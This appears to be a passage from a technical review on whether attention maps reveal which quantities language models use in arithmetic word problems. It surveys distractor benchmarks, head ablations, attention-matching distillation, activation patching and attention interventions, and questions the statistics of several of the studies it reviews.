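Models can also use numbers they should ignore, a failure that is easier to produce on purpose. GSM-IC, a benchmark from 2023, added one irrelevant sentence to problems from GSM8K. *GSM-Symbolic* later introduced GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer, and reported drops in accuracy of up to 65%. Długosz and colleagues left the GSM-NoOp problems out of their retest of *GSM-Symbolic*. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* found that much of the effect of supposedly irrelevant facts can come from facts that a reader might reasonably consider relevant.

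Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoided that ambiguity by generating problems from graphs. Each node is a quantity, and each link shows that one quantity depends on another. The solution follows a known path through the graph, and every quantity off that path is a distractor. In one problem, an Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. The number of Zion Markets in a Science Park is 1 more than that, and the number of Meat Markets on the Arts Campus is 4 times the number of Zion Markets in the Science Park. The question asks for the number of Meat Markets, which is 4 × (3 + 1) = 16. The problem also includes an Engineering Campus with 4 T&T supermarkets, which is irrelevant to the question.

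The GSM-DC benchmark scores solutions on three measures. Path accuracy requires that a solution include every dependency on the path and no quantity off it. Step accuracy also requires that all the arithmetic be correct. Answer accuracy requires only a correct final result. The difference between the first two scores separates arithmetic errors from other failures, but path accuracy counts dropping a needed quantity and adding an unneeded one as the same error. It also seems to penalise a solution that calculates an irrelevant quantity but never uses it, even though this wouldn't affect the answer.

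Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination of distractor count and solution length. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Both were strong commercial models in early 2025, so their low scores with a single distractor suggest that the benchmark's strict format and unnatural wording are difficult in themselves. The arithmetic is also unusual because it keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 16 becomes 1.

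Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as growing roughly as a power of the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent is 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The second exponent doesn't fit the step accuracies, because it would make the error rate nearly four times as high with fifteen distractors as with one, and the rate rose only from 57% to 81%.

Training on distractors helped a great deal. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 30,000 problems each and tested both on problems with distractors and up to 15 steps:

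| Training problems | Path accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without distractors | 41.3% | 35.9% |
| With distractors | 74.7% | 73.2% |

Even when the first version chose the right path, it made an arithmetic error about 13% of the time, compared with 2% for the second. Yang and colleagues conclude that irrelevant quantities disturb calculation as well as the choice of path. If they are right, some miscalculations are also failures to ignore a number, although the two can look different in a written solution.

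### Tempting wording and extra digits

A distractor clause adds both words and numbers, and either could lower a model's accuracy. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested the two separately. Because the GSM-NoOp problems aren't public, they had a language model propose new tempting clauses, picked one for each type of problem by hand, and checked a random sample of the results. They also wrote neutral clauses that used the same numbers only as description, and neutral clauses without digits. The table shows by how many percentage points each clause lowered the accuracy of three open models that wrote out their reasoning.

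| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no digits | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral, with numbers | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Tempting, with the same numbers | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

Extra words alone had almost no effect on performance. Extra numbers lowered it somewhat, but most of the drop came from wording that made the numbers seem relevant. The size of that drop depends on how strongly the clauses suggest using the numbers, and Qu and Gomes selected the clauses partly for this. Some clauses may also be ambiguous enough to justify using the number.

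### Which models still fail

Results for stronger models are mixed. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) put irrelevant material before questions from eleven benchmarks. The mathematics benchmark was AIME25, a small set of competition problems. The added material was a random document, a random chat history, or a text that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

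| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b lost at most 8 points, and the similar text lowered their scores no more than a random document did. DeepSeek-R1 lost 35 points with the similar text, although it is much larger than Qwen3-4B, which lost about 23 in every condition. These distractors are outside the problem, so the test may be easier than one with an extra number in the middle of Dave's story.

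*DAGGER* (2026) covers the harder case of distractors inside word problems, in Bengali. Among ordinary models, the largest drop in accuracy was 40.7 points, from 53.7% to 13.0%, for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Models trained to reason at length did much better but still lost 14 to 20 points, while using about five times as many tokens. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to those in the question.

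Models, even open ones with 9 to 70 billion parameters, have therefore mostly stopped failing when the irrelevant text is neutral and contains no numbers. Small models and some large ones still fail when an irrelevant number looks relevant. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. Those models solve much harder mathematics, so they probably don't fail often on school problems, but that success doesn't measure how they handle irrelevant numbers that look relevant.

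### Why more attention to numbers isn't always better

A model needs to give the 90 some attention to leave out the yellow peaches for the right reason. It may also attend to the 90 before using it by mistake, and the attention map looks the same in both cases.

Qu and Gomes found this ambiguity inside Llama-3.3-70B. They took problems where the model had fallen for a tempting clause and located the first sentence of its solution that used a number from that clause. Then they measured how each head's attention to the clause affected the probability of that sentence's first token. In the notation used earlier for contribution weights, a head's score is

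$$D = \sum_{p \in C} \alpha_{rp}\,(w_t \cdot u_p)$$

Here $C$ is the set of positions in the clause, $r$ is the position just before the sentence, $\alpha_{rp}$ is the attention weight from $r$ to $p$, and $u_p$ is the converted value vector. The vector $w_t$ comes from the model's final matrix and determines the score of the sentence's first token, $t$. A positive $D$ means the head pushes the model towards the sentence that uses the distractor, and a negative $D$ means the head pushes the model away from that sentence.

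Suppose two heads each give a weight of 0.3 to a single position in the clause. If $w_t \cdot u_p$ is 0.02 for one head and −0.02 for the other, their scores are 0.006 and −0.006, so their effects cancel. An attention map would show two equally bright cells, or one bright cell if it averaged over heads.

In layers 23 to 36, Qu and Gomes found 163 heads that pushed towards the distractor and 134 that pushed against it. They then removed these heads while the model worked on problems it normally solves, and doubled their output on problems where a distractor had misled it:

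| Heads | Still solved after removal | Corrected after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing against the distractor | 47% | 51% |
| Pushing towards the distractor | 6% | 33% |
| Both groups | 2% | 45% |
| Random heads from other layers | 98% | 19% |

Doubling the heads that push against the distractor corrected about half the failures. But removing the heads that push towards it did the most damage on ordinary problems, and doubling them also corrected more failures than doubling random heads, so they evidently do something necessary that the score doesn't measure. Qu and Gomes warn against using the score to decide which heads cause the failure. The random heads came from outside layers 23 to 36, so the comparison also doesn't show how much damage removing other heads within those layers would do. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing the heads that push against the distractor did more damage than removing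 those that push towards it, so the roles of the two groups differ between models.

These layers matter because they seem to be where Llama-3.3-70B works out which operations to perform. Qu and Gomes replaced the hidden states of a misleading problem with those of its neutral version. Doing this at layer 22 or earlier fully restored the correct answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. The numbers reached the answer position only around layer 40, at least when the model answered without written reasoning, so the misleading clause had already changed the choice of operations by then. An attention map from layer 40 might therefore show the model attending to every number those operations require, even though the operations are wrong.

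In the same experiment, removing both groups of heads made the model drop a condition. In one problem, a fog bank takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city that is 42 miles across, so it needs 398 ÷ 3 × 42 = 5,572 minutes to cover the city. The model read the quantities correctly and worked out the time per mile, but then gave 398 minutes as the time for the whole city. Two people who didn't know which heads were missing judged samples of 60 such failures. They agreed that the model had understood the problem but applied wrong or missing operations in 91% of cases, compared with 10% when random heads were missing. Masking retrieval heads, by contrast, had made a model miss facts in the question. Reading a number and planning to use it therefore depend at least partly on different parts of a model, which is the strongest evidence here against premise 4.

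Attention to distractors can still accompany errors. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple arithmetic questions padded with irrelevant figures, such as the probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. The model showed far more strong attention to the irrelevant text when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. They infer that the model often relies on misleading signals. But the error could also cause the attention, since a model that has started to calculate with the cat's weight will keep attending to it.

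*Understanding LLM Attention on Useless Numbers in Word Problems*, a student project from MIT, tested Llama-2-7B on 100 subtraction problems like "Jack starts out with 7 sponges and Jill takes 4", with an added fact about 2 badges. The prompt asked for a short answer without reasoning, and the model solved 55 of the problems. Its attention to the useless number did not differ significantly from its attention to the needed ones. Attention also didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The project averaged attention over whole layers, which could have hidden individual heads that distinguish the numbers.

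The students also multiplied the attention scores of the useless number before the softmax. Halving the scores seemed to help slightly, and raising them made the model more likely to give the useless number as its answer. This is weak evidence, because each setting had only 30 problems. Attention scores can also be negative, and halving a negative score raises the attention to that number instead of lowering it. For example, halving −2 gives −1, which is a higher score.

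MoLSAKI trains the small model to match an attention map rather than simply rewarding attention to numbers, but the map includes any attention Llama3-8B gives to numbers the solution should leave out. If Llama3-8B attends to the 90 in order to exclude the yellow peaches, the small model may learn to attend to the 90 without learning to exclude it. The MoLSAKI model does solve the peaches problem, but it may have learned to do so from the written solutions, which leave out irrelevant numbers.

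## Whether the maps track correct answers and causal importance

Some experimental results support using attention maps as evidence. Small models trained to reproduce a larger model's map solve slightly more problems. Attention also differs between correct and incorrect solutions, and it partly agrees with measures obtained by intervening in a model. A map could have all these properties without showing which quantities the model used, so the details of each experiment matter.

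### Training a small model to copy the map

MoLSAKI trains a small model to minimise a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solution}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

The first term falls as the small model gets better at predicting the answer directly from the question, and the second as it gets better at predicting the larger model's written solution. Chen and colleagues compare MoLSAKI with three other methods. One uses only the first term, so it trains the small model on answers alone. DSS uses the first two terms, and MMIloss adds a third of its own. MoLSAKI's third term is a penalty for differences between the attention maps:

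$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\sum_{n} T[s,n]\,\log\frac{T[s,n]}{M[s,n]}$$

Here $S$ is the number of steps, $T[s,n]$ is the share that number $n$ gets in step $s$ of the larger model's map, and $M[s,n]$ is the corresponding share in the smaller model's map. Each map is a weighted mix of its model's layers. Chen and colleagues fix the mixing weights for the larger model, while the smaller model learns its own. The penalty is zero if the two maps are identical.

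The penalty is very weak because the shares come from a softmax, which flattens the rows. In the invented table for Dave's problem, step 4 gives 0.14 to the 10 in the question and 0.02 to the 14. If a small model swapped these two values and matched the rest of the row, the penalty for that row would be about 0.003 over the table's five columns. With shares from plain division, it would be about 0.61. A weak penalty can still influence training, but this one is almost the same whether a model attends to the right number or the wrong one.

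The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 Large after training on Llama3-8B's solutions. The last column gives MoLSAKI's lead over the better of DSS and MMIloss as a number of problems.

| Test set | Problems | DSS | MMIloss | MoLSAKI | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 200 | 48.0% | 47.0% | 49.5% | 3 |
| SingleEq | 108 | 36.1% | 37.9% | 39.8% | 2 |
| AsDiv | 406 | 30.3% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 6 |
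| GSM8K | 1,318 | 12.4% | 12.5% | 15.1% | 34 |

Training on answers alone gave 10% on SVAMP, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the written solutions. If two models' errors were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 5 points on SVAMP and 1.3 points on GSM8K. The 1.5-point lead on SVAMP could therefore easily be due to chance, while the 2.6-point lead on GSM8K is about twice its standard error.

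The best argument for the result is its consistency. With Qwen2.5-32B as the larger model and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama as the smaller one, MoLSAKI again scored highest on all four test sets, by about 8, 4, 3 and 38 problems. It also scored highest on a commonsense test, where Chen and colleagues matched attention to keywords instead of numbers. But on that test GPT-2 Large scored only 21.0% with MoLSAKI and 19.4% with MMIloss, and guessing among five options would give 20%.

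Two details make the leads less certain. Chen and colleagues say their scores are averages over three runs. On 200 problems, such an average would be a multiple of 0.5 only about a third of the time, yet all 24 of their SVAMP scores are, so they look like scores from single runs or rounded averages. Also, with GPT-2 Medium, MoLSAKI beat MMIloss on SVAMP only when $\beta$ was 1.0, the value used for the main results. Chen and colleagues list no separate set of problems for choosing $\beta$, so they may have chosen it by its score on the test problems. On SingleEq and AsDiv, MoLSAKI kept its advantage for most values of $\beta$.

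### Which layers the small model copies

If the map helps because it shows where Llama3-8B reads the numbers, copying the layers that read them should help most. Chen and colleagues matched single layers of Llama3-8B to single layers of GPT-2 Medium and averaged the accuracy on SVAMP and AsDiv:

| Layer of Llama3-8B | GPT-2 layer 8 | GPT-2 layer 17 | GPT-2 layer 24 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 30.8% | 32.5% | 30.5% |
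| 14 | 31.3% | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| 15 | 31.4% | 31.5% | 31.8% |
| 32 (last) | not tested | not tested | 35.5% |

On the same average, DSS scored 29.1%, MMIloss 34.4% and MoLSAKI's full mixture of layers 37.5%. The pair of last layers tied with the pair of layers 14 and 24, as both scored 43.0% on SVAMP and 28.1% on AsDiv. However, Chen and colleagues print an average of 35.8% for the pair of last layers, which would make it the best single pair.

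The tie weakens the case that the middle layers hold the valuable information. In bare sums, the last position of Llama-3-8B receives the numbers in layers 15 and 16, long before layer 32. If the same is true of written solutions, a map of the last layer mostly shows attention after that transfer. Yet copying the last layer's map helped just as much. Layer 13 is one of the three layers that dominate MoLSAKI's mixture, yet copying it alone gave a lower average than MMIloss in all three pairings.

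Chen and colleagues report no control in which the small model learned from scrambled maps, for example with the columns in random order. Such maps would contain the same amounts of attention but assign them to the wrong numbers. If they helped as much as the real maps, the gain could not come from learning which number each step needs. It might come from learning to attend to numbers in general, or from any extra constraint that keeps a small model from overfitting its 800 training problems. Chen and colleagues also report no control in which the small model learned to match attention to ordinary nouns in the same word problems, so the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

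Another of their experiments suggests that the attention map need not come from the model that wrote the solution. They trained GPT-2 Large on solutions written by PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model, and took the attention maps from Llama3-8B as it processed PaLM's text. MoLSAKI averaged 39.3% over three test sets, against 36.4% for DSS and 35.5% for MMIloss. This lead is larger than the one with Llama3-8B's own solutions (40.5% against 38.5%), although MoLSAKI scored slightly below MMIloss on AsDiv.

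Llama3-8B did not produce those solutions, so its maps can't show how PaLM used the numbers. The maps might still be a useful hint about the text if a model reading a good solution also attends to the numbers each step needs, but that is a weaker claim than saying which quantities a model used to reach its own answer. Even some maps for Llama3-8B's own solutions have this limitation. When the model got a training problem wrong, Chen and colleagues showed it the correct answer and had it write a new solution, so the map is for a problem the model had not solved unaided.

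### Attention in right and wrong solutions

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer section, which usually goes through the solution again in a shorter form. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, from April 2026, examines how the answer section attends to the chain of thought. For each answer token $i$, the researchers rescale its attention weights on the $T$ tokens of the chain of thought so that they add up to 1. They write these shares as $\tilde{P}_{ij}$ and compute an average position, the attention centroid:

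$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \frac{j}{T}\,\tilde{P}_{ij}$$

A centroid near 0 means the token attends mostly to the start of the reasoning, and a centroid of 1 means it attends only to the end. In correct solutions, the centroid tended to move steadily forward as the model wrote its answer, while attention kept returning to a few key passages, such as the constraints and the conclusion. The researchers call this pattern benign self-reading.

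Three people judged whether the pattern was present in solutions to GSM8K problems by a distilled 8-billion-parameter model, meaning a Llama model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They first judged 200 random solutions, and then a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

| Sample | Right, with pattern | Right, without | Wrong, with pattern | Wrong, without | Judges disagreed |
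|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random solutions | 159 | 12 | 3 | 23 | 3 |
| 50 right and 50 wrong | 48 | 2 | 4 | 46 | 0 |

In the random sample, 98% of the solutions with the pattern were right, compared with 34% of those without it. This association is much stronger than any Chen and colleagues report. The study doesn't mention whether the judges knew which answers were right, and knowing this could have influenced them in unclear cases.

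The pattern may arise because the answer section repeats the reasoning steps in order, so its attention moves forward through them. A long chain of thought full of false starts is harder to repeat in order, and it is also more likely to end in a wrong answer. Orderly attention could then be a sign of orderly reasoning without causing the right answer.

The pattern is much less informative about which numbers the model used. The centroid reduces a row of attention weights to one position. A token that gives half its attention to the passage at 0.2 and half to the passage at 0.8 has a centroid of 0.5, the same as a token that attends only to the middle. The maps' columns are also tokens of the chain of thought, not the numbers in the problem. Suppose a model's reasoning about Dave's tickets stops at 14 − 2 = 12, and its answer section repeats that calculation. The centroid would move forward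 as expected, even though the model had left out the 10. The study doesn't explain the seven wrong solutions that showed the pattern, but an error like this would produce a wrong solution that shows it.

The study's main example of scattered attention shows why reading the model's text is still necessary. Grady has 20 red cubes and 15 blue ones, and gives Gage 2/5 of the red and 1/3 of the blue. "If Gage had 10 red numbered cubes and 12 blue numbered cubes", how many does he have in total? The model's reasoning went back and forth between 22 and 35 before settling on 35, which the benchmark counts as correct. The answer section then treated the 10 and the 12 as the numbers after the gift and got the problem wrong. The scattered attention indicates that something went wrong, but only the text shows that the model had switched to a different interpretation of the 10 and the 12.

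The researchers also used the pattern to improve models. They scored solutions by how closely their attention followed it, then averaged the hidden states of high-scoring correct solutions and, separately, those of low-scoring incorrect ones. They added the difference between the two averages to a model's hidden states as it solved problems. This raised accuracy by up to 2.6 percentage points, from 85.8% to 88.4% on GSM8K. But the same steering method without the attention scores reached 87.5%, so selecting solutions by their attention accounts for at most 0.9 points of that gain, or about 12 problems. Across three models, three test sets and three steering methods, the version with attention scores was more accurate in all 27 comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

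Part of each score comes from labels that GPT-5 and Gemini models gave to good and bad passages in the reasoning. The gain doesn't depend on those labels, because a version without them still reached 87.6%, compared with 86.7% for the corresponding method without attention scores. In another test, steering only the answer section raised accuracy from 85.8% to 86.6%. But the steering changes hidden states, so the improvement could come from other differences between good and bad solutions rather than from the change in attention.

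A sign of correctness is stronger evidence about a mechanism if it comes from an intervention. For example, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) gave 13 models arithmetic problems with a flipped sign and overwrote the activations of selected units with their values from the original problems, using random units as a control. The models tended to answer correctly the problems where this had the largest effect. This predictor of correctness is a causal effect, whereas the centroid is only an observation. Neither identifies which quantities a model used in a word problem.

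### How far attention agrees with interventions

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues compared attention with two kinds of intervention on the same solutions. They studied a distilled model with 14 billion parameters on ten hard problems from the MATH collection, with one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

They looked for heads that attend mostly to a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads, and scored each sentence by how much attention these heads gave it. They then used two interventions to test whether a sentence mattered. In resampling, they had the model continue 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it, counting only cases where the replacement sentence had a different meaning. If the two sets of continuations differed a lot, the sentence mattered. In suppression, they blocked all attention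 to a sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for later sentences changed.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 |

A rank correlation of 0.22 means that one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The agreement is weak but consistent, since attention and resampling correlated positively in 18 of the 20 solutions. The two interventions also agreed only weakly with each other, although that comparison used links between pairs of sentences instead of scores for single ones. Flaws in attention as a measure therefore don't fully explain its weak correlations with the interventions. Resampling captures a sentence's total effect, including effects through later sentences,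 while suppression aims at direct effects and puts the model in an unfamiliar state. The correlation between the two interventions rose to 0.34 for links between sentences fewer than five apart.

Receiver heads attended most to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check a result. They attended very little to calculations, which make up about a third of the text. But when Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, the calculations changed its answer the most. A map from these heads would therefore be faint at the sentences where the model combines its numbers.

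Resampling also gave calculations low scores, but a calculation can be necessary for the answer and still score low if the plan has already determined it. In one solution, the model converts the base-16 number 66666 to decimal and reaches 419,424 + 6 = 419,430. If someone deleted the result, the model would almost certainly write it again. The earlier sentence proposing the conversion was more influential, because replacing it with another sentence often led to a wrong answer. Suppression did find links from the sentence with 419,430 to later sentences that check this value, so it can show where a model reuses a number it has written.

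Bogdan and colleagues also removed receiver heads while the model worked on 32 problems. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference. Removing 512 of the 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing other heads, taken from the same layers where possible, lowered it to 37%. The receiver heads therefore matter somewhat more to accuracy than others, but their role is less distinct than that of the retrieval heads whose removal made Mistral-7B miss facts in the question. The scores also depend on a sentence's position. Later sentences compete with more earlier ones for attention, but are closer to the sentences that attend to them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, though they corrected for it only by ignoring the nearest sentences.

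Attention can also be checked against the steps that a conclusion logically needs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning*, did this with CLUTRR, a collection of puzzles about family relationships whose solutions list the earlier steps that each step relies on. They gave two Llama models the correct steps so far and measured attention as the models went on to the next step. On average, the models attended significantly more to the earlier steps that the next step relied on than to the others.

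This supports the first premise of the argument, that a map shows where each step attends, and it suggests that attention often goes to sensible places. But the list of needed steps describes the puzzle and may not match what the model computed. A needed step also usually mentions the same people as the next step, so a model that only matches names would show the same difference. Blocking attention to a needed step, or changing a relationship in it, would show whether the model relied on that step.

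Wang and colleagues then used attention to choose between possible next steps. Their search favours candidates that attend strongly to earlier conclusions the solution has not used yet. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding this rule raised accuracy from 45.1% to 46.6% on a logic test and from 32.1% to 33.6% on a mixed one, gains of 3 problems out of 204 and 4 out of 280. Neither test consists of arithmetic word problems. The diagnostic form of the claim treats low attention as a sign that a conclusion has gone unused, but the search identifies unused conclusions by checking whether later steps repeat their wording.

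### From the reasoning to the answer

*From Reasoning to Answer* combines attention maps with activation patching in three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In all three, the answer section attended substantially to the chain of thought and relatively little to the question. A map of the answer section could therefore show little attention to any number in the problem even if the model had used all of them earlier. The heads that attended most to the reasoning were mainly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of the Llama version. In some of these heads, attention moved through the reasoning from start to finish as the model wrote its answer.

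For the patching, the researchers used pairs of simple questions, such as whether 5 or 6 is the right number of sides for a pentagon, and the same for a hexagon. They copied the hidden state at the conclusion of the reasoning from one run into the other. If $d$ is the score of one answer minus the score of the other, they measured the effect as

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{hexagon}}}{d_{\text{pentagon}} - d_{\text{hexagon}}}$$

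A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means that the model now scores "5" as far above "6" as it does for the pentagon. In the paper's detailed example, the effect reached about 0.5. If the model scored "5" four points above "6" for the pentagon and four points below it for the hexagon, a value of 0.5 would mean that the patch made the two scores equal. The effect was larger when the reasoning ended in the same format as the answer.

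The patch stopped working in roughly the same middle layers that contain the heads attending to the reasoning, and patches at the answer's own position began to work there. This fits the idea that those heads move the conclusion into the answer. But the two results only agree on a range of layers. The researchers did not remove or patch the heads themselves, so other heads in those layers might move the conclusion instead. The task also only requires the model to carry over a conclusion it has already written, without calculating anything.

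The same paper contains a dropped number. The problem is to simplify

$$4(3r^3 + 5r - 6) - 6(2r^3 - r^2 + 4r)$$

and to give the result as $Ar^2 + Br + C$. The correct result is $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered $6r^2 - 4r$. In its reasoning it states that "C is 0". Averaged over all heads, attention before this statement went mostly to nearby words. One head in layer 16, by contrast, attended strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0 and can be ignored. The researchers conclude that the model confused the missing $r^3$ term with the constant.

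The example supports looking at selected heads instead of averages, but the diagnosis is doubtful. Before it wrote that C is 0, the model had already dropped the −24 when it combined the terms into $0r^3 + 6r^2 - 4r$. C is 0 in that expression, so an attention map for the later statement shows the wrong step. Nobody blocked attention to the remark about $0r^3$ to see whether the statement would change.

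The head also attended to the −24 itself, which appears as a bright spot on the map, but the answer did not include it. This is a counterexample either to the premise that attention to a number carries its value or to the premise that a value carried into a step enters its calculation. The researchers suggest that the model had the −24 available and that a feedforward network then mishandled it, but they did not test this.

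### Blocking attention to worked examples

The strongest evidence that attention affects answers comes from experiments that change the attention itself. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that contain worked examples before the question. In one problem, Mary has 6 jars of sprinkles, each jar decorates 8 cupcakes, and each pan holds 12, so she can fill 6 × 8 ÷ 12 = 4 pans. Llama-3-8B answered 4 with one worked example, but when the example was about jars that hold 160 quarters each, it computed 6 × 160 = 960 and ended with 10 pans.

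Yan and colleagues traced the error with a score that multiplies attention weights by gradients. The 160 in the worked example stood out when the model was about to write the wrong number, and here the bright cell did mark a number that the model used. The written solution also shows that the model used it, because 160 appears nowhere in Mary's problem, but the score helps locate when the model took the number from the example.

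Their method, few-shot attention intervention, tries to prevent such errors. In each layer, it measures how much attention each token in the worked examples gives to itself. A high value suggests that the token contains little information from the tokens around it, like a 160 that is no longer linked to quarters. The threshold is 1 divided by the token's position in its example, or 0.02 for the 50th token. If a token exceeds the threshold, the method sets the next output's attention to that token to zero in all heads of that layer. It never blocks the first token of the prompt, which is the attention sink.

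| Model | AQuA, before and after | GSM8K, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 22.8% → 36.2% | 1.6% → 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.9% → 46.9% | 70.3% → 71.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 66.1% → 66.5% | 91.3% → 91.3% |

Llama-3-8B gains 5.9 percentage points on AQuA, or 15 of 254 multiple-choice problems, and about 12 of 1,319 problems on GSM8K. The 70-billion-parameter model gains one problem on AQuA and none on GSM8K, so there is little reason to expect the method to help the strongest models of 2026 much. GPT-Neo gained the most on AQuA although it could solve almost nothing on GSM8K, so some of the AQuA gains may come from how models choose among the listed options rather than from better use of the numbers.

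Yan and colleagues also blocked all attention to the worked examples, which reduced the errors that the examples caused but lowered accuracy on problems that the model otherwise solved every time. Their selective method left those problems almost unaffected, which is good evidence that it does less harm than blocking everything. They did not compare it with blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens (about 16% of each worked example in Llama-3-8B), so it is unclear how much the results depend on which tokens are blocked.

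Unlike Dangal and Shakya's uniform bonus for function words, this intervention clearly changed the answers. But the tokens it blocked most often were equals signs and the double angle brackets that mark calculations in GSM8K, and the method selected them by their attention to themselves, not by how much attention they received from the answer. The result shows that some attention links to the worked examples matter, but not that a number was used because it received a lot of attention, or that blocking attention to a misleading number is always right. Qu and Gomes found that some heads that attend to a misleading clause make the model less likely to use it.
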